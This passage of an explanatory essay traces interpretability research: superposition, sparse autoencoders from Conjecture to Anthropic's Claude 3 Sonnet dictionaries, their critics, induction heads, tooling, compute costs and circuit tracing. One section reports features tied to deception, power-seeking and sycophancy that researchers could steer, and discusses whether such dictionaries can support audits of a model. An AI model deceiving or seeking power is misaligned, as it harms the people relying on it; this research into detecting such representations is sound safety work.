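They had also spent a long time trying to train language models without superposition, but gave up because neurons could still be polysemantic. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among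 three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

### Who published what first

Anthropic's September 2022 paper on superposition proposed dictionary learning as one of three possible responses to superposition. Zeyu Yun and colleagues had already applied it to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer in 2021, though with fewer features than dimensions.

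A group outside Anthropic was the first to show that a plain sparse autoencoder might be enough to separate features in superposition. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They invented twice as many feature directions as there were dimensions, mixed a few at a time into each vector, and trained an autoencoder on the vectors. It recovered the original directions, which slightly surprised them, because an autoencoder can rebuild its input well and still learn the wrong directions. The method also worked when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true set of features.

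The same report's results on real text were much less conclusive. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia and applied autoencoders of various sizes to its MLP activations. On synthetic data, dictionaries of different sizes had contained matching features, but here their features often differed. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected these autoencoders were undertrained.

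Sharkey also came to think that the penalty makes autoencoders systematically underestimate how active features are, and a reader of the report gave an example. If an autoencoder with one feature has to reproduce the number 2, and λ is 1, its loss is (2 − f)² + f, where f is the feature's activation. This is lowest at f = 1.5, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature's activation even when it has found the right feature.

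Sharkey then supervised a project that moved to open-weight language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The team trained its sparse autoencoders on 5–50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour per run on one graphics processor.

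To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples of text that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. On average, the features scored much better than individual dimensions, random directions or the output of two standard statistical methods, though this advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one. Scores also varied between features. Of the first five in one dictionary, the highest score was 0.57, for a feature representing the number 5, while a feature that GPT-4 described as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11.

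Cunningham and colleagues also tested how features affect a model's output. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly reduced the logit for "s", the letter that often follows an apostrophe in English. In another test, they gave the 410-million-parameter model sentences about one person giving something to another and tried to change which name it gave as the recipient. To get the same change in output, they needed to edit fewer dictionary features than components from a standard statistical method.

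Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" came out on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the Pythia paper.

| Published | Group | Network | Activations studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Synthetic vectors, then a six-layer transformer | MLP layers |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Mainly the residual stream |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic | One-layer transformer | MLP layer |
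| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer |

Outsiders therefore published first, and on deeper language models than the one in Anthropic's 2023 paper. The groups were in contact, and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had commented on Conjecture's interim report before it came out. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one approach among several, but Sharkey thinks the report sped up Anthropic's research agenda by only 0.1 to 4 months.

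### One layer, 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues chose what they considered the simplest language model that nobody properly understood. It had one attention block, one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text dataset, instead of Anthropic's own data so that outsiders could repeat the work.

A single layer is also convenient because its features affect the logits almost linearly. Researchers can therefore estimate each feature's effect by multiplying matrices, as in the 2021 work on attention. The autoencoder is not trained on these effects, so they are a fair test of whether a feature belongs to the model's computation or only reflects patterns in the text.

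The autoencoder's training set was large even though the model was tiny. The researchers ran the model on 40 million pieces of text, took 250 activation vectors from each, and shuffled them. This gave them 10 billion vectors, of which they used just over 8 billion. At 16 bits per number, 10 billion vectors of length 512 take up about 10 terabytes. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. The largest had about 134 million weights in its two matrices, compared with 131,072 weights in the MLP layer it was meant to explain.

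These 8 billion vectors were at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used. More data made the features look sharper to the Anthropic researchers. At four points in training, they also reset dead features, which had stopped activating, to point towards inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Cunningham and colleagues had run into the same problem on MLP layers, where sometimes fewer than half the features in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons were active enough to score. Data and engineering gave Anthropic an advantage here even though its language model was far smaller than either Pythia model.

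### The Arabic feature

Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features, and one of the clearest responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5.

No single neuron corresponds to the Arabic feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. The feature's direction draws on many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1. Someone inspecting the layer one neuron at a time would probably never have noticed that it represents Arabic.

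When the researchers removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and learned a separate dictionary for it. The most similar feature in that dictionary also responds to Arabic script, and the two features' activity has a correlation of 0.91. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

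The Arabic feature misses the prefix "al-", which has its own feature in the dictionary. Larger dictionaries divide concepts further, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three do. One responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is a good argument for the method, because nobody would have thought to look for that distinction. But splitting makes it doubtful that a layer has a definite number of features. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

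### Human ratings and a model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature because it was easy to check, so it is weak evidence about the typical feature. To test a broader sample, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave up to 14 points based on how confident he was in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the text that activated the feature or neuron and the tokens it made more likely. He scored 412 separate ranges of activation to avoid judging only the strongest examples. Although the result depends on one rater, the gap was large. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that he usually couldn't even form a hypothesis about a neuron.

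Neel Nanda, working outside Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on an open one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. But more than half of the features were almost never active, and he could not work out what they represented as a group. Anthropic had found a similar group in its own dictionaries and suspected that training the autoencoder had created it.

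The researchers also measured how much of the layer the dictionary captures. When they replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept up to 94.5%. They warn that these percentages probably overstate how much the dictionary captures, since a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer can reach similar figures.

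In the most revealing control, the researchers shuffled the numbers inside each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed everything it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. They then used Claude to describe the features and predict their activity, much as Cunningham and colleagues had done with GPT-4. The median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the original. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, which made them very easy to describe.

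Scoring features by the tokens they promote gave the opposite result. Claude was given a description of a feature and had to judge whether the feature makes a particular token more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features, 53% for neurons, and 50% for the shuffled model's features, which is no better than guessing. So a high score for describing when a feature is active is weak evidence that the feature reflects anything the model learned, and evidence about the feature's effects is much stronger.

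### From 4,096 features to 34 million

At the end of the 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues estimated that in a larger model, a dictionary 100 times the size of a single 10,000-neuron MLP layer would need an autoencoder with about 20 billion parameters. Training it might also require a large part of the model's own training text, because many features are rare. They thought the autoencoder could cost more than the model. Conjecture had given the same warning in 2022, based on a tentative estimate that a model with 256 dimensions held over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because people read too much into it.

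Bricken and colleagues thought companies like their own would have an advantage if the method worked, because much of the remaining difficulty would be engineering at scale, in which frontier labs "have significant expertise".

Seven and a half months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. The team studied the exact version that customers were using. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the Pythia paper, had by then joined Anthropic and was one of the authors.

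Anthropic's researchers reduced the compute needed by studying only the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so the autoencoder is smaller, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Anthropic has not published the width of the residual stream, but the largest autoencoder needs about 67 billion weights for every 1,000 dimensions.

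A run of that size takes too much computing power to repeat until it works. The researchers first had to work out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between features and training steps, since the amount a run uses is proportional to the product of the two. They trained many smaller autoencoders and found that the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased. The best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to set the length of the largest run and to choose a range of learning rates to test. Labs plan the training of language models in the same way, so Anthropic already had this skill.

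More features did not bring a proportional gain, because many were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in dictionary | Dead | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the features counted as dead may just be very rare. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead features.

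Interpreting the features is a separate expense. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues considered testing a whole dictionary by having a large language model predict every feature's activity from its description. They estimated that testing 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500–$25,000.

### What the features of Claude 3 Sonnet represent

The features are far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to brain science, famous people, sarcasm and errors in code. Many respond to the same concept in several languages. Some also respond to pictures of it, although the researchers trained the autoencoders only on activations from text. A feature for security vulnerabilities is active on insecure code and on discussions of vulnerabilities.

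Abstract features are harder to verify than a feature for Arabic script, which the researchers could define by its characters. No list of tokens defines a topic such as neuroscience, so they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well samples of text matched each proposed description, on a scale from 0 to 3. They chose features with simple interpretations for the detailed examples, and they say these are not representative.

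They could also steer the model by fixing a feature at a chosen value while it generated text. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is the more important kind of evidence because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. It is still limited, because such an extreme value takes the model well outside its normal operation.

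The features that matter most for safety concern deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous weapons. Changing these features changed the model's output in related ways. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the existence of these features. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, so finding that representation does not mean that the model lies.

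They also say that the set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully describe the model's computations. The second problem already existed in the one-layer model, and the larger dictionary did not solve it.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

*Scaling Monosemanticity* showed that dictionary learning could produce interpretable features in a large model. Critics have since asked whether those features are the right ones and whether they are useful.

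*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) extended the concern raised by Anthropic's shuffled model. Common measures of an autoencoder's quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers. Researchers therefore can't establish a dictionary's value just by reporting that it reconstructs activations well and that a language model can describe its features. The result does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless, since the Arabic and Golden Gate Bridge features both passed tests of their effects, which these measures do not cover.

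Even for a trained model, the reconstruction leaves a lot out. In the smaller Pythia model, replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token, from 25 to 40. That is an increase in loss of about 0.47 nats, more than the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in Anthropic's induction-head study. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. This gap may not matter much to someone who wants to understand one feature, but it matters a great deal for an audit, because the missing part could contain whatever the auditor is looking for.

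Sharkey, who did as much as anyone to start this line of work, has listed further problems. He thinks the features are probably too fine-grained and don't necessarily match the units the network uses. A dictionary also doesn't show how its features interact.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activations. A probe also takes much less compute, because it needs no dictionary. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

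This is strong evidence against using a dictionary to detect something that researchers can already define and label. It is less relevant to finding things that nobody expected, such as the feature for base64 strings that encode text. A probe could not have found that feature, because someone would first have had to think of the distinction and collect examples. Whether dictionaries are worth training therefore depends on how often they reveal something important that nobody had thought to look for, which a list of interesting features doesn't show.

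Anthropic's later research on interference weights addresses part of Sharkey's complaint about interactions by trying to separate real connections between features from by-products of compression. Checking the features themselves remains a problem. When Anthropic reissued *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2026, the abstract still listed the incomplete set of features and the lack of rigorous tests as significant limitations.

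## What the small-model work needed, and who else had it

Dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet took computing power and engineering that few groups outside the frontier labs could match. The earlier work on attention heads needed much less of both. Anthropic's papers from 2021 and 2022 end with detailed statements of who contributed what, so readers can identify what the work needed and check who else had it.

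### Four researchers and the company around them

The 2021 paper has 25 authors, but Elhage and colleagues credit its framework mainly to four of them: Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, who developed it over about a year of conversations and experiments. Elhage created the attention-only networks. Olah and Nanda analysed them, relying heavily on earlier experiments, many by Elhage and Olsson. The 2022 paper has 26 authors, but Olsson did most of the research, mentored by Olah.

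Other staff provided the tools and computing infrastructure these researchers used. Elhage wrote Garcon, a tool for looking inside models of any size, with help from three colleagues. He and Olsson also built an internal website where researchers could edit text and watch the activations and attention patterns change. Olah wrote PySvelte, a library for interactive diagrams. Most of Anthropic's technical staff worked on the software for training models across many processors, and Tom Henighan and Nova DasSarma ran the cluster.

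Other organisations could have put four capable people on the problem for a year. Nanda had joined Anthropic after a degree at Cambridge and several research internships, according to AXRP, so the work did not require long experience at a frontier lab. Olah's background was much rarer, because few people had reverse-engineered a neural network. But he gained that experience on InceptionV1, before Anthropic existed, so it did not depend on the company's large models.

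### What large models contributed

Although the paper's examples are small, Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 statement that "our framework was informed by experiments on large models". They add that all of Anthropic's interpretability research depends on having models to study, including large ones.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" doesn't specify which parts of the framework came from large models, but it contains some clues. One of its main ideas is that layers use the residual stream to send each other information. In models with a wide residual stream, the researchers found that token embeddings took up only a small fraction of the dimensions, which left the rest free for this information. They also illustrate how induction heads work with an example from a larger model, so they had already seen induction heads in bigger networks when they published the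 two-layer result. They may not have made their discoveries in small models first, even though they published those results first.

The 2022 statement is more specific and supports the opposite conclusion. Olsson and colleagues record that Olah first saw the bump in the loss curve in a two-layer model. Anyone who trained such a model and plotted its loss in enough detail could have seen it.

So the record shows one important discovery in a small network and an unspecified contribution from large ones. The large models may mainly have given the researchers confidence that induction heads were worth a year of work. That would have been a real advantage over an outsider, who could not have known whether a pattern in a two-layer network was just a curiosity. But this is conjecture, and neither statement confirms it.

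### Ideas that were already public

Much of the mathematics was available to anyone. Elhage and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that most of their observations about transformers were not new, and that their contribution was to use them for reverse engineering. The closest precedent was a paper by Dong and others on what self-attention networks can express. It analysed paths through the network and derived the same structure as Elhage and colleagues' path expansion.

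An outsider had also used the additive structure of the residual stream. In 2020, the pseudonymous author Nostalgebraist published the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through a model. This roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Elhage and colleagues started from a similar observation but multiplied out the weights of each component to tell which head was responsible for which part of the prediction.

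Previous-token heads were known too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with discovering them, but Olsson and colleagues wrote that it was already widely accepted that such heads form in many language models. The new finding was that another head uses their output to compute its keys. Researchers who looked only at attention patterns would have seen one head attending to the previous token and another attending to the token about to be repeated, with no reason to connect the two.

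Kaplan and others had even published a hint that something changes between one layer and two. They reported in their work on scaling laws that one-layer transformers do not follow the same curve as larger ones. Olsson and colleagues think this is probably because one-layer transformers lack induction heads.

An outside group could therefore have assembled most of the theory from published work. Elhage and colleagues think they differed from earlier attention researchers mainly in their goal. Earlier researchers had described where heads attend, while Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain a whole network from input to output.

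### Garcon and its public counterpart

Elhage and colleagues call Garcon the crucial piece of software behind their analysis. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software works. A researcher starts a server by giving it a name and the location of a stored model, then connects to it from a notebook, an interactive document for running code. The model has named "probe points" at the places a researcher might want to inspect. The researcher can attach a short function to a probe point to record or replace the numbers that pass through it. To remove a neuron, for example, the researcher attaches a function that sets its activation to zero.

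This is simple when a model fits on one graphics processor. A large model may be spread over several computers, and the neuron could be on any of them. Garcon runs one process on each processor and synchronizes them. It sends the researcher's function to every process and collects the results, so the same commands work on a model of any size.

The function runs where the model is, which saves a lot of time. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers might run millions of texts through a model and keep the ten that activate the neuron most. The function can update this list as the texts go through. Sending every activation back to the researchers would make the job orders of magnitude slower.

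Garcon has only about 1,000 lines of code, but it depends so heavily on Anthropic's other software that the code would be of little use elsewhere. The company published a description of Garcon but not the code.

Outsiders didn't need Garcon to study a two-layer network. Elhage and colleagues explain that researchers often study small models in ordinary notebooks, using a feature of the free PyTorch library that gives access to activations. They built Garcon because this method breaks down when a model no longer fits on one machine. Garcon also made small-model work more convenient, since servers could keep popular models loaded. It must also have helped researchers who saw something in a two-layer network look for it in a model with billions of parameters.

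Nanda lost access to Garcon when he left Anthropic to do independent research. He became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" and wrote TransformerLens, a free library whose main features he modelled on Garcon's. It can load more than 50 open models, record any internal activation, and edit or replace activations as the model runs. He also released several small transformers of his own, including attention-only ones.

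Nanda's TransformerLens shows that an outsider could rebuild the useful part of Garcon for public models, although Nanda had used Garcon and knew what to build. Until he released TransformerLens in 2022, outsiders had to put together their own tools, which slowed them down even if it didn't stop them.

### What the models cost to train

Anthropic did not publish how much compute it used to train its small models, but anyone can estimate it. A common rule is that training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations to calculate how to adjust it.

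The small models in the 2022 study have a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. The output matrix therefore has 50.3 million parameters, and two attention layers add 4.7 million, for a total of about 55 million. The embedding matrix does not count here, because looking up a token's vector takes almost no computation. For 10 billion tokens, the cost is

6 × (5.5 × 10⁷) × 10¹⁰ = 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

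A processor that does 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about nine hours. That speed is roughly a third of the rated peak of an Nvidia A100, a leading data-centre processor at the time.

The schedule of saved snapshots implies that the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on at least 137 billion tokens. The first 2¹¹ steps covered 2.15 billion tokens, or about a million per step, and training continued for at least 2¹⁷ steps. The total was probably higher, because the number of tokens per step increased during training.

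| Task | Operations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Train the two-layer attention-only model | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 hours |
| Train all 12 small models | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6 days |
| Run 50,000 ablations on small models | 3–4 × 10¹⁹ | 4–5 days |
| Train the 13-billion-parameter model | At least 1.1 × 10²² | At least 3.5 years |

The 6ND rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers, which matters for texts as long as the 8,192 tokens used here. Including it increases the two-layer model's compute by up to 46%, which brings the training time to about 13 hours for that model and about nine days for all 12 small models. Processors also tend to handle small matrices less efficiently than large ones, but even at a third of the assumed speed, the two-layer model would take less than two days.

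At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor, the two-layer model costs about $40 to train and the large one more than $90,000. The large model also needs many processors working together, because a single one would take three and a half years. Anthropic needed its training software and cluster for that. A university group could easily have paid for the small model but would have struggled to train the large one.

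The ablations did not need a cluster either. Olsson and colleagues call them by far the most computationally intensive of their measurements, but each was a small job that ran on a single processor, and the team could often use spare capacity.

These figures cover only the published runs. A year of research also includes failed experiments and unpublished models, which could have cost many times more. Even if the total were a hundred times higher, the two-layer work would have cost about $4,000.

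### Two early replications

Anthropic invited outside researchers who were also studying induction heads to comment on the 2022 paper, and published two replications with it.

Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with one previous-token head and one induction head. His team then tested how well a simple description of each head could replace it. They replaced a head's attention scores with scores calculated from the description, and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. For example, if a model's loss is normally 3.00, rises to 3.20 without the head, and is 3.07 with the calculated scores, the description recovers 0.13 of the 0.20 increase, or 65%.

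For the previous-token head, a rule of always attending to the token one place back recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, the rule was to attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, or to the first token of the text if there was no earlier copy. This recovered about 65%, and allowing matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

Redwood confirmed the induction circuit and measured how much the simple account of it left out. About a quarter of the induction head's effect remained unexplained, even when the account included longer matches. This test was more exact than any Anthropic had published for its own two-layer network, and Redwood ran it without a frontier model.

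Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used computing power provided by EleutherAI to look for induction heads in larger public models. He gave OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo a long extract from *Harry Potter* with the first paragraph repeated. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, one head in layer 12 attended from nearly every token in the repeated paragraph to the token that had followed it in the original. He found similar heads in GPT-2, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

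Lieberum used the behavioural definition from the 2022 paper, so he did not establish that these heads use the two-head circuit, and he called them "potential" induction heads. Still, a student with borrowed processors could check whether Anthropic's finding held in models that the company had not trained and that had more than a billion parameters.

In both replications, the researchers already knew what to look for. The replications are good evidence that outsiders had the means to find induction heads, but weaker evidence that they would have found them unprompted.

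### Why the heads appear suddenly

Olsson and colleagues had shown that induction heads form abruptly but had not explained why. Academic groups took up the question, mostly with very small networks.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on images of handwritten characters. Three of the five researchers were at University College London and two at Google DeepMind. Each training sequence showed two labeled characters, then repeated one of them, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could only succeed by looking back. It soon learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while before rising quickly to nearly 100%.

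To find the cause of this jump, the researchers held parts of the circuit at their correct behaviour from the start of training and watched how the rest developed. They call this clamping. It separated the circuit into three parts:

- The first layer copies each token's identity to the next position.
- The second-layer head matches its query to the right key.
- The same head copies the label it finds to the output.

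When the network had to learn only one of these, its loss fell smoothly. The jump appeared when it had to learn them together.

A simplified version of the researchers' own toy model explains why. Suppose three numbers, a, b and c, measure how well the network has learned each part, and the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Training changes a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)bc. If a, b and c all start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. Each part helps little until the others work, so all three improve slowly at first and then speed each other up. The jump doesn't require a sudden change in the data or training procedure.

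Singh and colleagues found that copying, as well as matching, could cause the delay. Previous research had concentrated on matching, which is how the head finds the right token, and treated copying as the easy part. The network took longer to learn matching when the data had more kinds of character, and longer to learn copying when there were more possible labels.

They also found a problem with removing heads one at a time, as Olsson and colleagues had done in their small models. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet when they switched off all the other second-layer heads, the strongest head still reached 98% accuracy. The heads were redundant, so removing them one at a time understated what each could do.

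All of these experiments ran on a 2018 MacBook Pro, and a standard training run took about seven minutes. Singh and colleagues say they worked at a small scale partly because of academic computing constraints, and also because they wanted to understand the network in more depth.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found another cause of delay. They trained small transformers on sequences of two or three symbols, in which each symbol depended only on the one before. The probabilities changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to estimate them from what it had read so far. The best estimate that symbol j follows symbol i is

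(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Here c_ij is how often j has followed i so far, N_i is how often anything has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. If i has appeared five times in a two-symbol sequence and j followed it four times, the estimate is 5/7. A two-layer network learned to approximate this estimate with a version of the induction head that attends to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

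The network first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted whichever symbols had been common in the sequence, and only later took the preceding symbol into account. When Edelman and colleagues changed the data so that counting common symbols didn't help, the network learned to use the preceding symbol much faster, apparently because the simpler solution no longer held it back.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reduces a small transformer to 19 quantities that change during training. Three of them were enough to form an induction head, and holding the other 16 constant made it form slightly faster.

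### From artificial tasks to real text

These experiments have the usual weakness of synthetic toy models, since real text is much more varied. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, addressed this by training their own small language models at Georgetown University, mostly with two layers and 50 million parameters. They found that induction heads begin to form after about

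574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

where B is the number of texts in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each text. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, that gives about 46 million tokens. With 512 texts of the same length, it gives about 407 million. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The size of the model made no significant difference.

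The formula is less accurate for Anthropic's small models. Each training step covered about a million tokens, in texts of 8,192 tokens, so the formula predicts roughly 0.4 billion tokens, while Anthropic reported a phase change after at least 1 billion. The comparison is loose because the formula marks the start of the rise and Anthropic used longer texts than any in Aoyama and colleagues' training runs. Anthropic's gradual increase in the learning rate may also have delayed the heads' formation.

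In 2022, Lieberum found that a network could learn induction from artificial sequences of only four tokens, and suspected that the necessary length depended on the data. Aoyama and colleagues at Georgetown later found support for this. On ordinary text, they found no induction heads with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. Short extracts of real text rarely repeat a pair of words, so an induction head has little to predict. When they selected training texts with more repeated pairs, the heads became stronger.

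Other researchers have tried to identify which training examples matter. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that useful examples were spread evenly through training, not concentrated just before the heads appeared. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples in the critical period. This fits Singh and colleagues' explanation that gradual learning can produce a sudden jump. Şahin and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Wang and Murfet gave some tokens more weight than others while training a language model with 3 million parameters. The weighting could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction.

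Outsiders' main difficulty was a shortage of early snapshots from larger models. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only public family with snapshots early enough to be useful. OLMo, another open family, has its first snapshot after 4 billion tokens, by which time the heads have probably formed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) got around the problem by retraining a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saving it every 100 steps. That is practical at this size but would be very expensive for a model with billions of parameters.

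Outsiders have made good use of training snapshots where they exist. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Abilities and the components behind them appeared after similar numbers of tokens regardless of model size. The heads performing a given function sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

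*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found a similar turnover among induction heads in three models with about a billion parameters each. Most of the heads that perform induction in the finished models appear within about the first 1% of training, but some of the strongest early heads later stop performing it. In one model, OLMoE, a leading head's score for selectively attending to the right token fell from 165 to 3. A researcher who examined only the finished model would not know that this head had ever performed induction.

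### Why Anthropic used small networks

If outsiders could afford these networks, why did a company with much larger models choose them? The documented reason, given by Elhage and colleagues in 2021, is that modern language models were too complex to study first. There may also have been organisational reasons, but the evidence for them is thinner.

Speed is the best-supported reason for using small models. Elhage and colleagues write that even a mid-sized model can be slow to load, and that they valued a short wait between having an idea and seeing the first graph. In the TransformerLens documentation, Nanda calls extremely short feedback loops one of the most enjoyable parts of the field. The compute required also limited the choice of models in at least one documented case, when Olsson and colleagues left their full-scale models out of the ablations. Speed plausibly influenced the choice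 of two-layer networks in 2021 too, but this is conjecture.

Small networks may also have been easier to publish. The 2021 network had only 24 heads, so the researchers could put an interactive diagram of all of it on a web page and let readers check it. They have not said that this affected their choice. Bricken and colleagues did state part of their motive for the one-layer model of 2023, which was to use a public dataset so that others could repeat the work. Pressure from journals is unlikely to explain the choice of small networks, because Anthropic published the papers on its own website.

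The idea that Anthropic studied tiny networks to keep its commercial models secret is also conjecture, and the timing makes it less likely. Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023, so in 2021 it had no public product to protect. In 2022 it published the width and the number of layers and attention heads for all six of its full-scale models, along with examples of what individual heads did. It later kept the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret but still published a study of the model's features.

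## What access to frontier models adds

Outsiders could easily afford to train a two-layer network like those of 2021, so a frontier lab's advantage has to come from something else. Access to a frontier model includes several things, and a group can have some without the others. A lab can read the weights and activations of its best models, keep checkpoints from their training, and study a model before its release. It can also change the training, and it has enough computing power to analyse the result. A group that downloads an open-weight model gets the weights and activations, can train the model further, and may get a few checkpoints, but it cannot study an unreleased Claude model.

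Anthropic used nearly all of this in two projects. In 2025 it traced how features inside a production model affect each other. In 2026 it identified words that a model was using in its computation but had not written.

### Tracing a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet does not show how its features are connected. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model, not its most capable one. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), described the method and applied it to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model, so Anthropic was again studying a small network alongside the one it wanted to explain.

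Polysemantic neurons make MLP layers hard to trace through, so the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for them. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder uses an MLP layer's input to predict the layer's output, so it imitates the computation. "Cross-layer" means that a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the output of later layers. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Together with the rest of the original network, it forms a "replacement model".

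To explain the model's answer to a particular prompt, the researchers take four steps:

1. They run the original model, record where every attention head attends, and fix the replacement model's attention to match.
2. Where the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP layers, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
3. They calculate how much each active feature, error node and input token contributes directly to each later feature and to the logits.
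4. They discard the weak contributions and group features with related meanings by hand.

The result is an attribution graph. The third step in building it relies on attention being linear once the attention patterns are fixed, which also made the 2021 networks readable. Apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. If a feature has an activity of 2 and its weight to a later feature is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to that feature's input.

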